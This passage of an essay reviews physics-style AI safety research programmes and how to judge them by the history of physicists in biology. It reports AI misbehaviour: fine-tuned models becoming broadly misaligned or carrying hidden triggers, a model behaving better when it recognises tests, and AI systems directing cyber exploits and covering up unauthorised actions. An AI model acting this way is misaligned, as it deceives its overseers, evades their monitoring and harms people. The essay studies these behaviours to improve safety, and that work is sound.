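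The physicists' measurements may yet help slow AI down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as the comparison of OpenAI's models shows. Developers could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. And a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan would add tests of the finished models and give outside evaluators access to them before release.

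## Physics-style research programmes on AI safety and their results, 2022 to 2026

Kaplan complained that loss, as a single average, gives little information about what a model will do. Four groups are using ideas from physics to find out more. Timaeus measures how freely a network's weights can vary without harming its performance, and Simplex predicts the shape of a network's internal activity from the source of its training data. A group around Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob wants to know which details of a network people can safely ignore, and Jamie Simon and his colleagues want a general theory of training. Some of these programmes have much more evidence behind them than others.

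### How tightly the data fix the weights

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to study statistical models with redundant parameters. Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, applies the theory to neural networks to study how structure forms during training, an approach called developmental interpretability.

The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. Take all the settings of the weights near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

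volume ∝ ε^λ

If the loss rises as w² when a weight moves a distance w from its best value, the weight has to stay within √ε of that value to keep the rise below ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the weight can move farther and λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Redundancy also lowers λ. If the loss is (u + v)², u can rise without changing the loss as long as v falls by the same amount, so the two weights together have a λ of 1/2. They would have a λ of 1 if the data fixed each weight separately.

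Watanabe's formula for the free energy, a quantity borrowed from statistical physics, uses λ to predict which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer. Such a learner considers all settings at once and gives more weight to those that fit the data. For each group of neighbouring settings,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss of the best setting in the group. The learner favours the group with the lowest F. Suppose that a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 20 higher. With 10,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 100 from its accuracy and loses 184 through its complexity, so the simple one wins. With 40,000 examples it gains 400 and loses 212. The learner switches at about 20,000, and fairly suddenly, much as water freezes at a particular temperature.

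Real training adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss instead of weighing all possible settings, so it might not show such jumps. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them by training a small transformer on ordinary text. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and this one had two layers and about 3 million weights. To estimate λ, they varied the weights at random, favouring low loss and staying near the current values, and measured how much the loss rose on average. The estimate is lower when the weights can move more freely without raising the loss much.

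The estimate levelled off several times, and the researchers used these plateaus to divide training into five stages. They then checked what the network learned in each stage.

| Training steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, using their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | to look back at the previous token |
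| 8,500 to 17,000 | to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The ability in the fourth stage lets a network predict "Lovelace" after "Ada" if "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared once in the text. For safety, a developer could monitor λ for signs that something new is forming, without knowing in advance what to look for, though someone would still have to find out what it was. Related work measures how parts of a network respond to small changes, which physicists call susceptibility. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) looks for clusters in these responses, and *Patterning* (2026) proposes using them to shape how a network develops.

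Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that changes in λ cause the changes in structure. They expect only large developments to appear as separate stages, so a narrow hidden aim might not show up. λ also fell during the third stage, although in the theory's standard account a jump to a better solution raises it.

The estimates are also hard to check in large models, because nobody can calculate the true λ of a large transformer. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check. If the data fix a model's weights more tightly, the model should tolerate less rounding of those weights before its loss rises. The researchers compressed language models from the public Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and found that models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. When they compressed the models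 by rounding, the relationship was linear over much of training.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), working outside Timaeus, then raised a serious doubt about the standard way of estimating λ. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they studied a Pythia model with a billion weights at 154 points in its training. They chose a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets in the right order. They found which of the model's 144 components it uses for this task by removing their outputs and seeing how its predictions changed. When they tried to estimate λ, the random wandering moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the area around the trained model. When they used a tether strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the tether.

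Ji and colleagues therefore confined the wandering to settings that preserve the model's predictions, and also measured how steeply those predictions change as each component's weights move. Changes in this steepness tracked changes in the component's importance with a typical rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this correlation largely reflected a trend across the whole model, so the measure is better for detecting that the model is changing than for identifying which component is responsible. Two other geometric measures were more specific to individual components.

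The compression results, which came a year earlier, partly answer this doubt, because a meaningless estimate would be unlikely to track compressibility so well. But an estimate can rank models correctly without measuring the λ that the theory defines, and then the theory's formulas wouldn't apply to it.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Computational mechanics grew out of research on how predictable chaotic systems are. Simplex, an organisation founded by the physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai, uses it to calculate what a neural network's internal activity should look like.

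Suppose that a hidden process repeats three steps for ever: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows this rule still has to work out which step comes next. In this theory a belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the process. After each new digit x, the observer updates it by

new b_j ∝ Σ_i b_i P(x, j | i)

where b_i is the probability that the process was in state i, and P(x, j | i) is the chance that it then produces x and moves to state j. At first each step has a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the random step comes next with probability 2/3, because the fixed step always produces a 1 and the random step does so only half the time. After a second 1 the observer is certain that a 0 comes next, since two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 and a random one.

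Two beliefs can give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for later ones. After 01, the next digit is the random one. After 10, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The odds are even in both cases, but the following digit is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second. A network trained only to predict the next token should therefore keep track of more than the odds for that token.

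With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For some processes, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on such a process and examined its residual stream, a running list of 64 numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional slice of this activity that closely resembled the predicted fractal.

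A flexible enough method can find almost any shape in 64 dimensions, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the slice on 20% of the inputs, the fractal also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

In a second experiment, the process produced two random bits and then a third that indicated whether they differed. There are 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, and many give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This is stronger evidence than the fractal, because the two explanations predicted different results.

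Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes, each of which takes two numbers to describe. A belief covering every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about each process take only 10 in total. The four-layer transformer received only the combined tokens, with nothing to indicate that five processes produced them. If it tracked the processes separately, 10 dimensions should account for 95% of the variation in its activity. If it tracked every combination, that should take 135 dimensions. The researchers measured 11. A larger network, with room to track every combination, gave similar results.

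They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking slightly inaccurate. The transformer still learned the separate version first and moved away from it only slowly. If large models do the same, researchers could study a model's picture of the world one small part at a time. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents, a setting closer to the situations that worry safety researchers.

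In the experiments on hidden processes, the researchers wrote the process themselves, so they knew what geometry to look for, but nobody knows the process behind ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that natural text has no labels to confirm that a pattern represents a belief, and that there is not yet a systematic way to test this. Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under extreme pressure to split the world into parts because they couldn't store every combination. Their argument gives good reason to expect parts but doesn't identify them.

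Regression also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Ji and colleagues relied on interventions because, they note, networks trained on brackets sometimes carry information without using it. Even a complete account of what a model infers about a text would not show which outcomes the model steers towards.

### What a description can leave out

Physicists use renormalisation to decide which details they can ignore. A chain of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, gives a simple example. Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbours relative to the temperature. The correlation between neighbours is tanh K, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as K grows, and the correlation between magnets two places apart is tanh² K. If a physicist drops every second magnet, magnets two places apart become neighbours, and their new coupling K′ satisfies

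tanh K′ = tanh² K

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11 over three rounds, so distant parts of the chain are practically independent. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks as they zoom out, and relevant if it grows.

Greenspan, a physicist at Principles of Intelligence, and Vaintrob, a mathematician there, want to do something similar for neural networks. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) observe that some AI systems already seem to work this way. An image generator that starts from noise settles the overall composition before the textures. Interpretability tools can also show coarser or finer detail. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, may have a single feature for scientists. With a larger dictionary,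 that feature splits into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

Their hope for safety rests on a property called separation of scales. Suppose that a tool describes a model by a few coarse features c and discards the fine details f. For some behaviour X that matters, such as how often the model deceives people, researchers would like to show that

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for any two versions f and f′ of the details. A dangerous behaviour could then not hide in whatever the tool left out. No current interpretability tool offers such a guarantee. But the bound that Greenspan and colleagues consider reasonably achievable is a statement about probabilities, and a strict bound remains an ideal. The achievable version is therefore weaker than the title suggests.

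This work has produced no experiment comparable with those of Timaeus or Simplex. The 2026 paper proposes building a toy model for studying renormalisation and a general tool for real networks. It also mentions new software that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy, which would allow tests against a right answer. One of its authors has since worked on the theory. *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories* (Jefferson and Ramakrishnan, 2026) treats each layer of a network as a site on a lattice and the weights as the links between sites. Its calculations cover only random networks before training, which have not yet learned any behaviour, and it leaves experiments for later.

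A sceptic could object that neural networks lack the clear notion of distance that renormalisation relies on in physics. Atoms have positions, and nearby atoms usually affect each other most. In a network, "near" might refer to words in a text, concepts with related meanings or patterns of activity, and each choice gives a different way of zooming out. Greenspan and colleagues accept this and expect a rich analogy rather than an exact correspondence. They reply that in physics, different ways of zooming out often lead to the same large-scale theory, and that a failure would help show which assumption was wrong.

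Physicists also know of "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which shrink as one zooms out but still affect large-scale behaviour. A secret trigger phrase might be an example in AI. It would rarely be active and would account for almost none of the variation in a model's activity, yet it could determine what the model does when someone uses the phrase. The paper lists such quantities among the possible causes of failure.

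Greenspan, who is part of the programme, has warned that physicists, especially theorists, tend to overvalue simplicity, for example by treating everything as a bell curve. She thinks such assumptions may work badly on messy data from the web. Linderstrøm-Lang made a similar complaint about Rashevsky's cells in 1936, but from outside Rashevsky's programme.

### A mechanics of training

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that would predict how networks train, much as classical mechanics predicts how objects move. They argue that parts of this theory already exist, and group the evidence under five headings: models that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits, simple laws, predictable training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

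One solvable model is a deep linear network, which has several layers but can represent only straight-line relationships. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out how it learns. With two layers and suitable starting weights, the strength a with which the network has learned a pattern grows, in suitable units of time, as

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. Growth is slow at first, then fast, and stops when a reaches s. Early on, a pattern four times as strong grows at four times the rate, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

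Another approach treats a network's layers as infinitely wide, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. In the version that theorists solved first, each weight moves so little during training that the network never develops new internal features. That version therefore leaves out much of what makes deep learning work. A different version scales down the final layer more strongly, which makes the weights move further, so the network does develop new features.

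The second version helps engineers choose the learning rate η, or step size. In a standard network, the best value changes with the width. If engineers scale the network as the theory prescribes, the best value stays nearly the same, so they can tune a small network and use the result in a large one. This is probably the programme's clearest success so far, although it helps developers build models more than it helps make them safe.

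The simple laws include the scaling laws and a regularity called the edge of stability. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a training step changes the distance w from the bottom to

w_new = (1 − ηc)w

With a learning rate η of 0.01, a curvature of 150 halves the weight's distance from the bottom at each step, though the weight lands on the opposite side. A curvature of 250 multiplies the distance by 1.5. The distance shrinks only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here. When researchers trained three kinds of network to classify images, using all the data at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists later explained why training didn't break down. The oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature. Unlike the scaling laws, this law comes with an explanation of why the threshold is 2/η.

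The evidence that different models behave alike is mixed. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. The internal activity of language and vision models also seems to become more alike as the models improve, but the size of this effect depends on the measure of similarity.

Simon and colleagues think their theory could help AI safety by identifying what regulators should measure and by testing the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. One assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. If training doesn't generally produce such directions, tools that search for them will miss some concepts.

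Some sceptics think that if a theory of deep learning were possible, it would have been found by now. Simon and colleagues answer that successful large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences took decades to develop. Some also object that language models are too complicated, but Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories, such as those about the learning rate, are already useful. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve it, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The argument about oversight is better because it holds however fast AI improves.

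### The right level of description

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should study AI from the top down. They criticised mechanistic interpretability, which tries to build up an explanation from small parts. They compared AI models with other complex systems, whose behaviour can seldom be usefully derived from a list of their parts. They preferred to start with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and to examine finer detail only where necessary.

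Simon and colleagues consider a similar objection, that a microscopic theory is too zoomed in to capture the behaviour that matters. They reply that deep learning will probably need a psychology to study a model's capabilities, personality and goals, as well as the physics and biology they hope for. They concede that physics, the part they work on, is the furthest from psychology.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Alignment is mostly about a model's goals, and nobody has shown how to infer those from the curvature of the loss. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism applies less to learning mechanics than to mechanistic interpretability, because many of the laws in learning mechanics already describe the network as a whole. But the quantities with simple laws, such as loss and curvature, aren't the ones safety researchers most want to know about.

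Working from the top lets researchers begin at once, with today's models and the properties they care about, but they mostly find what they thought to look for. A pattern that accompanies honesty in every test might not do so in a new situation, and it's hard to predict when it will fail without some knowledge of the mechanism. Ji and colleagues' study suggests a way to use both levels. They intervened on the model to establish which parts mattered, then checked whether the geometry was consistent with the results.

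### Average behaviour and rare failures

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to strict bounds on the worst case. This makes sense for a theory of training, because real networks do much better than the guarantees of classical learning theory can explain. Safety researchers, however, worry about rare failures, such as a hidden goal that affects one conversation in a million and barely changes the average.

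By the formula that Luria and Delbrück used for their cultures without mutants, a test of 100,000 conversations has a chance of

e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

of finding nothing. If people then have 100 million conversations with the model, it will fail about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the failures occur at random. An attacker who searches for the inputs that cause them will do much better than chance, and a model that can recognise a test may fail only outside it.

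An average can even improve while rare cases get worse. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear relationship from examples. Between 40,000 and 320,000 training steps, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large numbers. The average error alone would have made this look like plain progress. The estimate of λ fell strikingly over the same period, which showed that the model was changing but not that the change was harmful.

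Simplex's measurements have a similar limitation. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activity, which is excellent evidence about how the transformer usually works. But in a large model, a mechanism that is almost never active could easily be in the remaining 5%. Greenspan and Vaintrob's programme is the only one of the four aimed directly at this problem, and it has the least experimental support.

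Average-case theory could still help if it predicts how a normal network develops, because researchers can then investigate networks that depart from the prediction. But Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture. A model deliberately trained to hide a goal may be one of those cases.

Researchers can also study rare behaviour without waiting for a guarantee. Greenspan and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary testing. On small models, researchers can check these estimates by drawing enough samples for the rare output to appear.

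## How to judge such programmes by the record in biology

It may take years to find out which of these programmes works, but funders have to decide now which ones to pay for. They usually ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety experts agree with one another about research proposals.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the opposite pair agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussion, they agreed on 68% of the preferences held with strong confidence,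 but only 65 of the 353 preferences were that confident.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Even on these clear cases, experts agree only an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

The researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal (90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15), and a commenter on the forum version objected to this. A grant panel would take longer and might agree more often, but its members could agree and still be wrong. Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which were best. Specific criticisms may be more useful than scores. When Warren Weaver asked for opinions on Rashevsky's cell models, the most valuable answer was Linderstrøm-Lang's complaint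 about how Rashevsky chose his assumptions.

### The cost of changing fields

A funder could also ask how well researchers usually do after they change fields. The careers of the famous physicists in biology are not enough to estimate this, because historians write mostly about groups that succeeded. Suppose 100 groups try something, five succeed, and the history books cover those five and two of the failures. A reader of the books would put the success rate at 71% instead of 5%.

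Hill, Yin and colleagues reduced this problem in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, by analysing more than 25 million papers, most of which nobody remembers. They compared the journals that each paper cites with the journals that the same researcher had cited before. If the lists a and b give the share of citations that go to each journal, then

pivot = 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

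The pivot is 0 if a researcher cites the same mix of journals as before and 1 if there is no overlap. A researcher who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot of 0.5.

For papers published in 2020, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for large pivots has grown over the past five decades, so the physicists who entered biology in the 1940s may have had better odds than those who enter AI now.

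Weaker researchers might change direction more often, which would produce the same pattern. Retractions can test this, because researchers who were building on a retracted paper have to look elsewhere however good they are. These researchers moved further from their earlier work than comparable researchers did, and the impact of their work fell. COVID-19 instead drew researchers into a new subject. Papers on it were highly cited, but those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work did worse than the rest.

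The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praises the data but criticises the study for not exploring the benefits of pivoting enough. It also raises concerns about the timing of rewards, changes in journal preferences, and the decision to compare journals instead of fields. Journals are an especially poor guide to AI safety, where much of the work appears on forums and company websites.

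The penalty also applies to the move into a new field. Once Delbrück had worked on phages for a few years, another phage paper was hardly a pivot. This fits Olby's finding that immersion in biology mattered. A funder might therefore expect a physicist's first papers on AI safety to be weak, and worry more if the fifth paper is still mainly about physics.

### Five questions

Questions about the programme itself depend less on taste or on a researcher's past. The record in biology suggests five:

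- Does the theory rule out any result that people can measure? Gamow's code implied that some amino acids could never be neighbours, so biochemists could refute it with a known protein.
- Have researchers tested it against a rival explanation? Luria and Delbrück found a quantity, the variance between cultures, for which two theories of resistance gave very different predictions.
- Does the model system contain the phenomenon of interest? Delbrück's seven phages always killed their hosts, so nobody could have discovered dormant viruses by studying them.
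- Do people from the host field, the one the newcomers have entered, take part? Delbrück's model of the gene relied on a geneticist's counts of mutant flies.
- Will the programme leave tools that others can use even if the theory fails? Delbrück never found his new paradoxes, but microbiologists still use his growth curve.

These questions fit the history partly because they come from it, so they are worth trying on cases that didn't suggest them. By 1950 Max Perutz had worked on haemoglobin for more than a decade and had a wrong theory of its structure. But his crystals certainly contained the structure he was looking for, chemists did most of the work, and better X-ray methods would have been useful whatever the protein looked like. The questions would have rightly favoured him. They would have counted against McCulloch and Pitts, whose on-off neuron was unrealistic and led to no experiment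 on nerves. A strict funder could have said little for their paper except that McCulloch knew the host field well, yet today's neural networks descend from it.

A good answer to one question can't make up for bad answers to all the others. Two ecologists helped to develop the 3/4 theory of metabolism, but it still had no test that distinguished it from its rivals. A young programme will have fewer answers than an old one, so it's fairer to ask whether its researchers have said what experiments would supply them.

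### Renormalisation as a worked example

Greenspan and Vaintrob's programme borrows physicists' methods for deciding which details to ignore. It is a good case to consider because it has few results to sway the judgment. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the details a network has learned to ignore from those a researcher's tool throws away. A good tool should ignore the same details as the network, because otherwise it may discard something the network uses.

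Researchers could test the programme's central idea, that the details a tool discards don't matter. If the idea is right, changing only those details should hardly change the behaviour being studied. Researchers could measure how often a model deceives users, scramble everything the tool ignores, and measure again. If the rate rose from 1% to 5%, the idea would be false for that tool and that behaviour.

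But Greenspan and colleagues haven't yet committed to a tool, a behaviour or a size of error. They expect that there may be several valid ways to zoom out on one network, and that the best may combine scales that researchers now track separately. Leaving these choices open is reasonable at an early stage, but unless researchers name the scale before an experiment, anyone could blame a failed test on the wrong choice of scale. The scale-free network theory became hard to test in much the same way, when its defenders allowed any slowly changing correction to the power law.

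The approach has not been tested against a rival either. Greenspan and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder's broad features split into narrower ones in a way that resembles what happens in physics at finer resolution. But almost any method that sorts things into groups will split large groups when it can make more of them, so this isn't evidence for renormalisation in particular. A better test would compare a tool based on renormalisation with ordinary compression at the same level of detail, to see which discards less of what matters for safety.

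The evidence on participation is mixed. Six of the paper's twelve authors are at Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, and the others are at universities and research institutes, several of them in theoretical physics. None lists an AI company as an affiliation, so the group may lack people who train and audit the largest models. The prospects for tools are better, because software that generates data with a known hierarchy would be useful even to people who think renormalisation will fail.

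The programme's weakest point is its model system. The artificial data have a hierarchy built in, but the programme is meant to make sure that dangerous behaviour isn't hidden in the details. A suitable test network would need to have some dangerous behaviour that could be hidden there.

### Small models that turn harmful

Safety researchers have started to build such networks. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies computer code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned, for example recommending that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

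To test whether insecure code alone was enough to cause this, they trained another model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. That model did not become broadly harmful.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for smaller and cleaner examples in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Training on insecure code had made an open model with 32 billion weights misaligned in only 6% of its answers, and a third of what it wrote was incoherent. They trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was coherent 99% of the time. Even a model with half a billion weights gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

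They could also produce it with a very small change. One of the tables of weights in a network is a matrix W, and they added to it the product of two lists of numbers, u and v:

W_new = W + uvᵀ

For a table with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, this takes 19,000 new numbers, whereas changing every entry would take 70 million. A researcher can study a change that small far more easily than the changes made by ordinary training.

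In this case the phenomenon appeared first in a large commercial model and researchers then reproduced it in small ones, so it almost certainly occurs at both sizes. Some of the mechanism may carry over too. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in one misaligned model's activity, and removing it from models trained on different data made those models behave better. In GPT-4o itself, OpenAI researchers found a feature for a toxic persona that controlled much of the effect, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo the effect.

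The rates are less likely to carry over. They went from 6% to 40% mainly because the researchers changed the training data, so they don't indicate how often a frontier model would go wrong. These models also misbehave openly, giving shocking answers to simple questions, whereas the models that worry safety researchers most would behave well until it mattered. Methods that catch the first kind may miss the second, much as experiments on seven lethal phages missed the dormant ones. Betley and colleagues did make a version that misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the prompt, which would better test whether a tool based on renormalisation discards something dangerous.

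Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind are wary of tiny models and specially built model organisms. They think these are so far from frontier models that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. They hold such projects to a higher standard but don't rule them out. Nanda and another member of the team helped write the paper on small misaligned models.

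### Two laboratories change course

The DeepMind researchers made this argument in December 2025, when they stopped treating a full explanation of neural networks as their main aim. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026.

One of DeepMind's reasons was disappointment with its own research. Its team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately the features reproduced a network's activity. The accuracy improved, but Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried to put the tools to use. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few clear features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler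 methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic supplied another reason. On the company's existing tests the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its internal activity on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, and took the difference, v. They then subtracted a multiple of v from the activity h while the model was running:

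h_new = h − αv

The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of the test. They didn't need a theory of how the network works as a whole, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Smith and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and tracks the real goal, and trying the simplest method first. They let curiosity guide some projects but aim to check after two weeks whether a direction is working. A proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss any serious deception.

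Anthropic's reasons were more urgent. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this. A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to this, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how easily people can monitor GPT-6 Astra.

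Critics think the change will make the field lose its best ideas. One reader of the DeepMind post replied that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by working out in advance how they would be useful, especially within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, and that if they have to beat less demanding methods on every task, researchers will drop work that improves their understanding and keep only what improves the score.

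Smith and colleagues agree that some of the field should do undirected research, though members of their team disagree about how much. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The team would also welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked.

Protein crystallography supports the critics up to a point. About 23 years passed between Perutz's arrival in Cambridge and Kendrew's detailed map of myoglobin. But Perutz had evidence from the start that there was a definite structure to find, and he had time to find it. If AI systems that could do great harm are only a few years away, a theory that takes two decades will come too late to help with them. If they are further away, or if simple methods do badly over the next few years, neglecting theory could be the worse mistake. The dispute is therefore partly about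 forecasts, which neither history nor the five questions can settle.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares them to a plant or a bacterial colony. The comparison fits how networks arise but not how researchers can study them. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that researchers can record far more from a language model than from living neurons. They can also save a network, change one thing and run it again. Luria had to infer from 87 cultures when his bacteria had mutated, but an AI researcher could check saved copies of a network to see when it changed.

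This access leaves physicists with less excuse for an untested theory. It also means that new measuring instruments, their clearest contribution to biology, may matter less in AI. But most outsiders can't see the weights of the leading commercial models, and hardly anyone can afford to repeat a frontier training run to check a theory.

Biologists also had organisms that stayed much the same. Crick and Brenner could use phage T4 in 1961 and build on what others had learned about it since the 1940s. The TASTE study includes five successive versions of Claude Opus, all released within about a year, so a finding about one of them may be out of date before anyone has repeated it. This is a reason to prefer theories about features that persist across designs. Smith and colleagues suggest superposition, the way networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. Public models that never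 change, such as the Pythia family, could serve as standard organisms, though they would fall further behind the models people use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, a problem that no phage researcher faced with bacteria. The difference between 0% and 8% shows how far this can distort a result. Suppressing the recognition only partly solves the problem, because subtracting something from a model's activity may change more than its belief that it is being tested. A theory of AI behaviour therefore needs evidence that the model acts the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests.

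AI systems now also do some of the research. Baig and colleagues built their test because people may have to automate safety research to keep up with progress in AI. Claude wrote all 135 of their proposals, so ideas are becoming easier to produce, and choosing between them is a larger share of the work. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could match the experts. But a model trained to agree with experts would also learn their mistakes. An AI trained on the views of phage researchers in 1945 would probably have advised against working on dormant viruses or DNA.

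Mistakes could also do more harm in AI safety than they did in biology. The comma-free code misled a few people for about four years, until an experiment corrected them, and it did little harm. Delbrück's doubts about dormant viruses did little damage because researchers at a laboratory in Paris didn't share them. If a company releases a dangerous model because a theory wrongly implied that it was safe, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. People can reasonably use a doubtful theory to decide where to look for problems, but they need much stronger evidence before using it to conclude that there are none. Lindsey's team already runs monitors that translate Claude's internal activity into text, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
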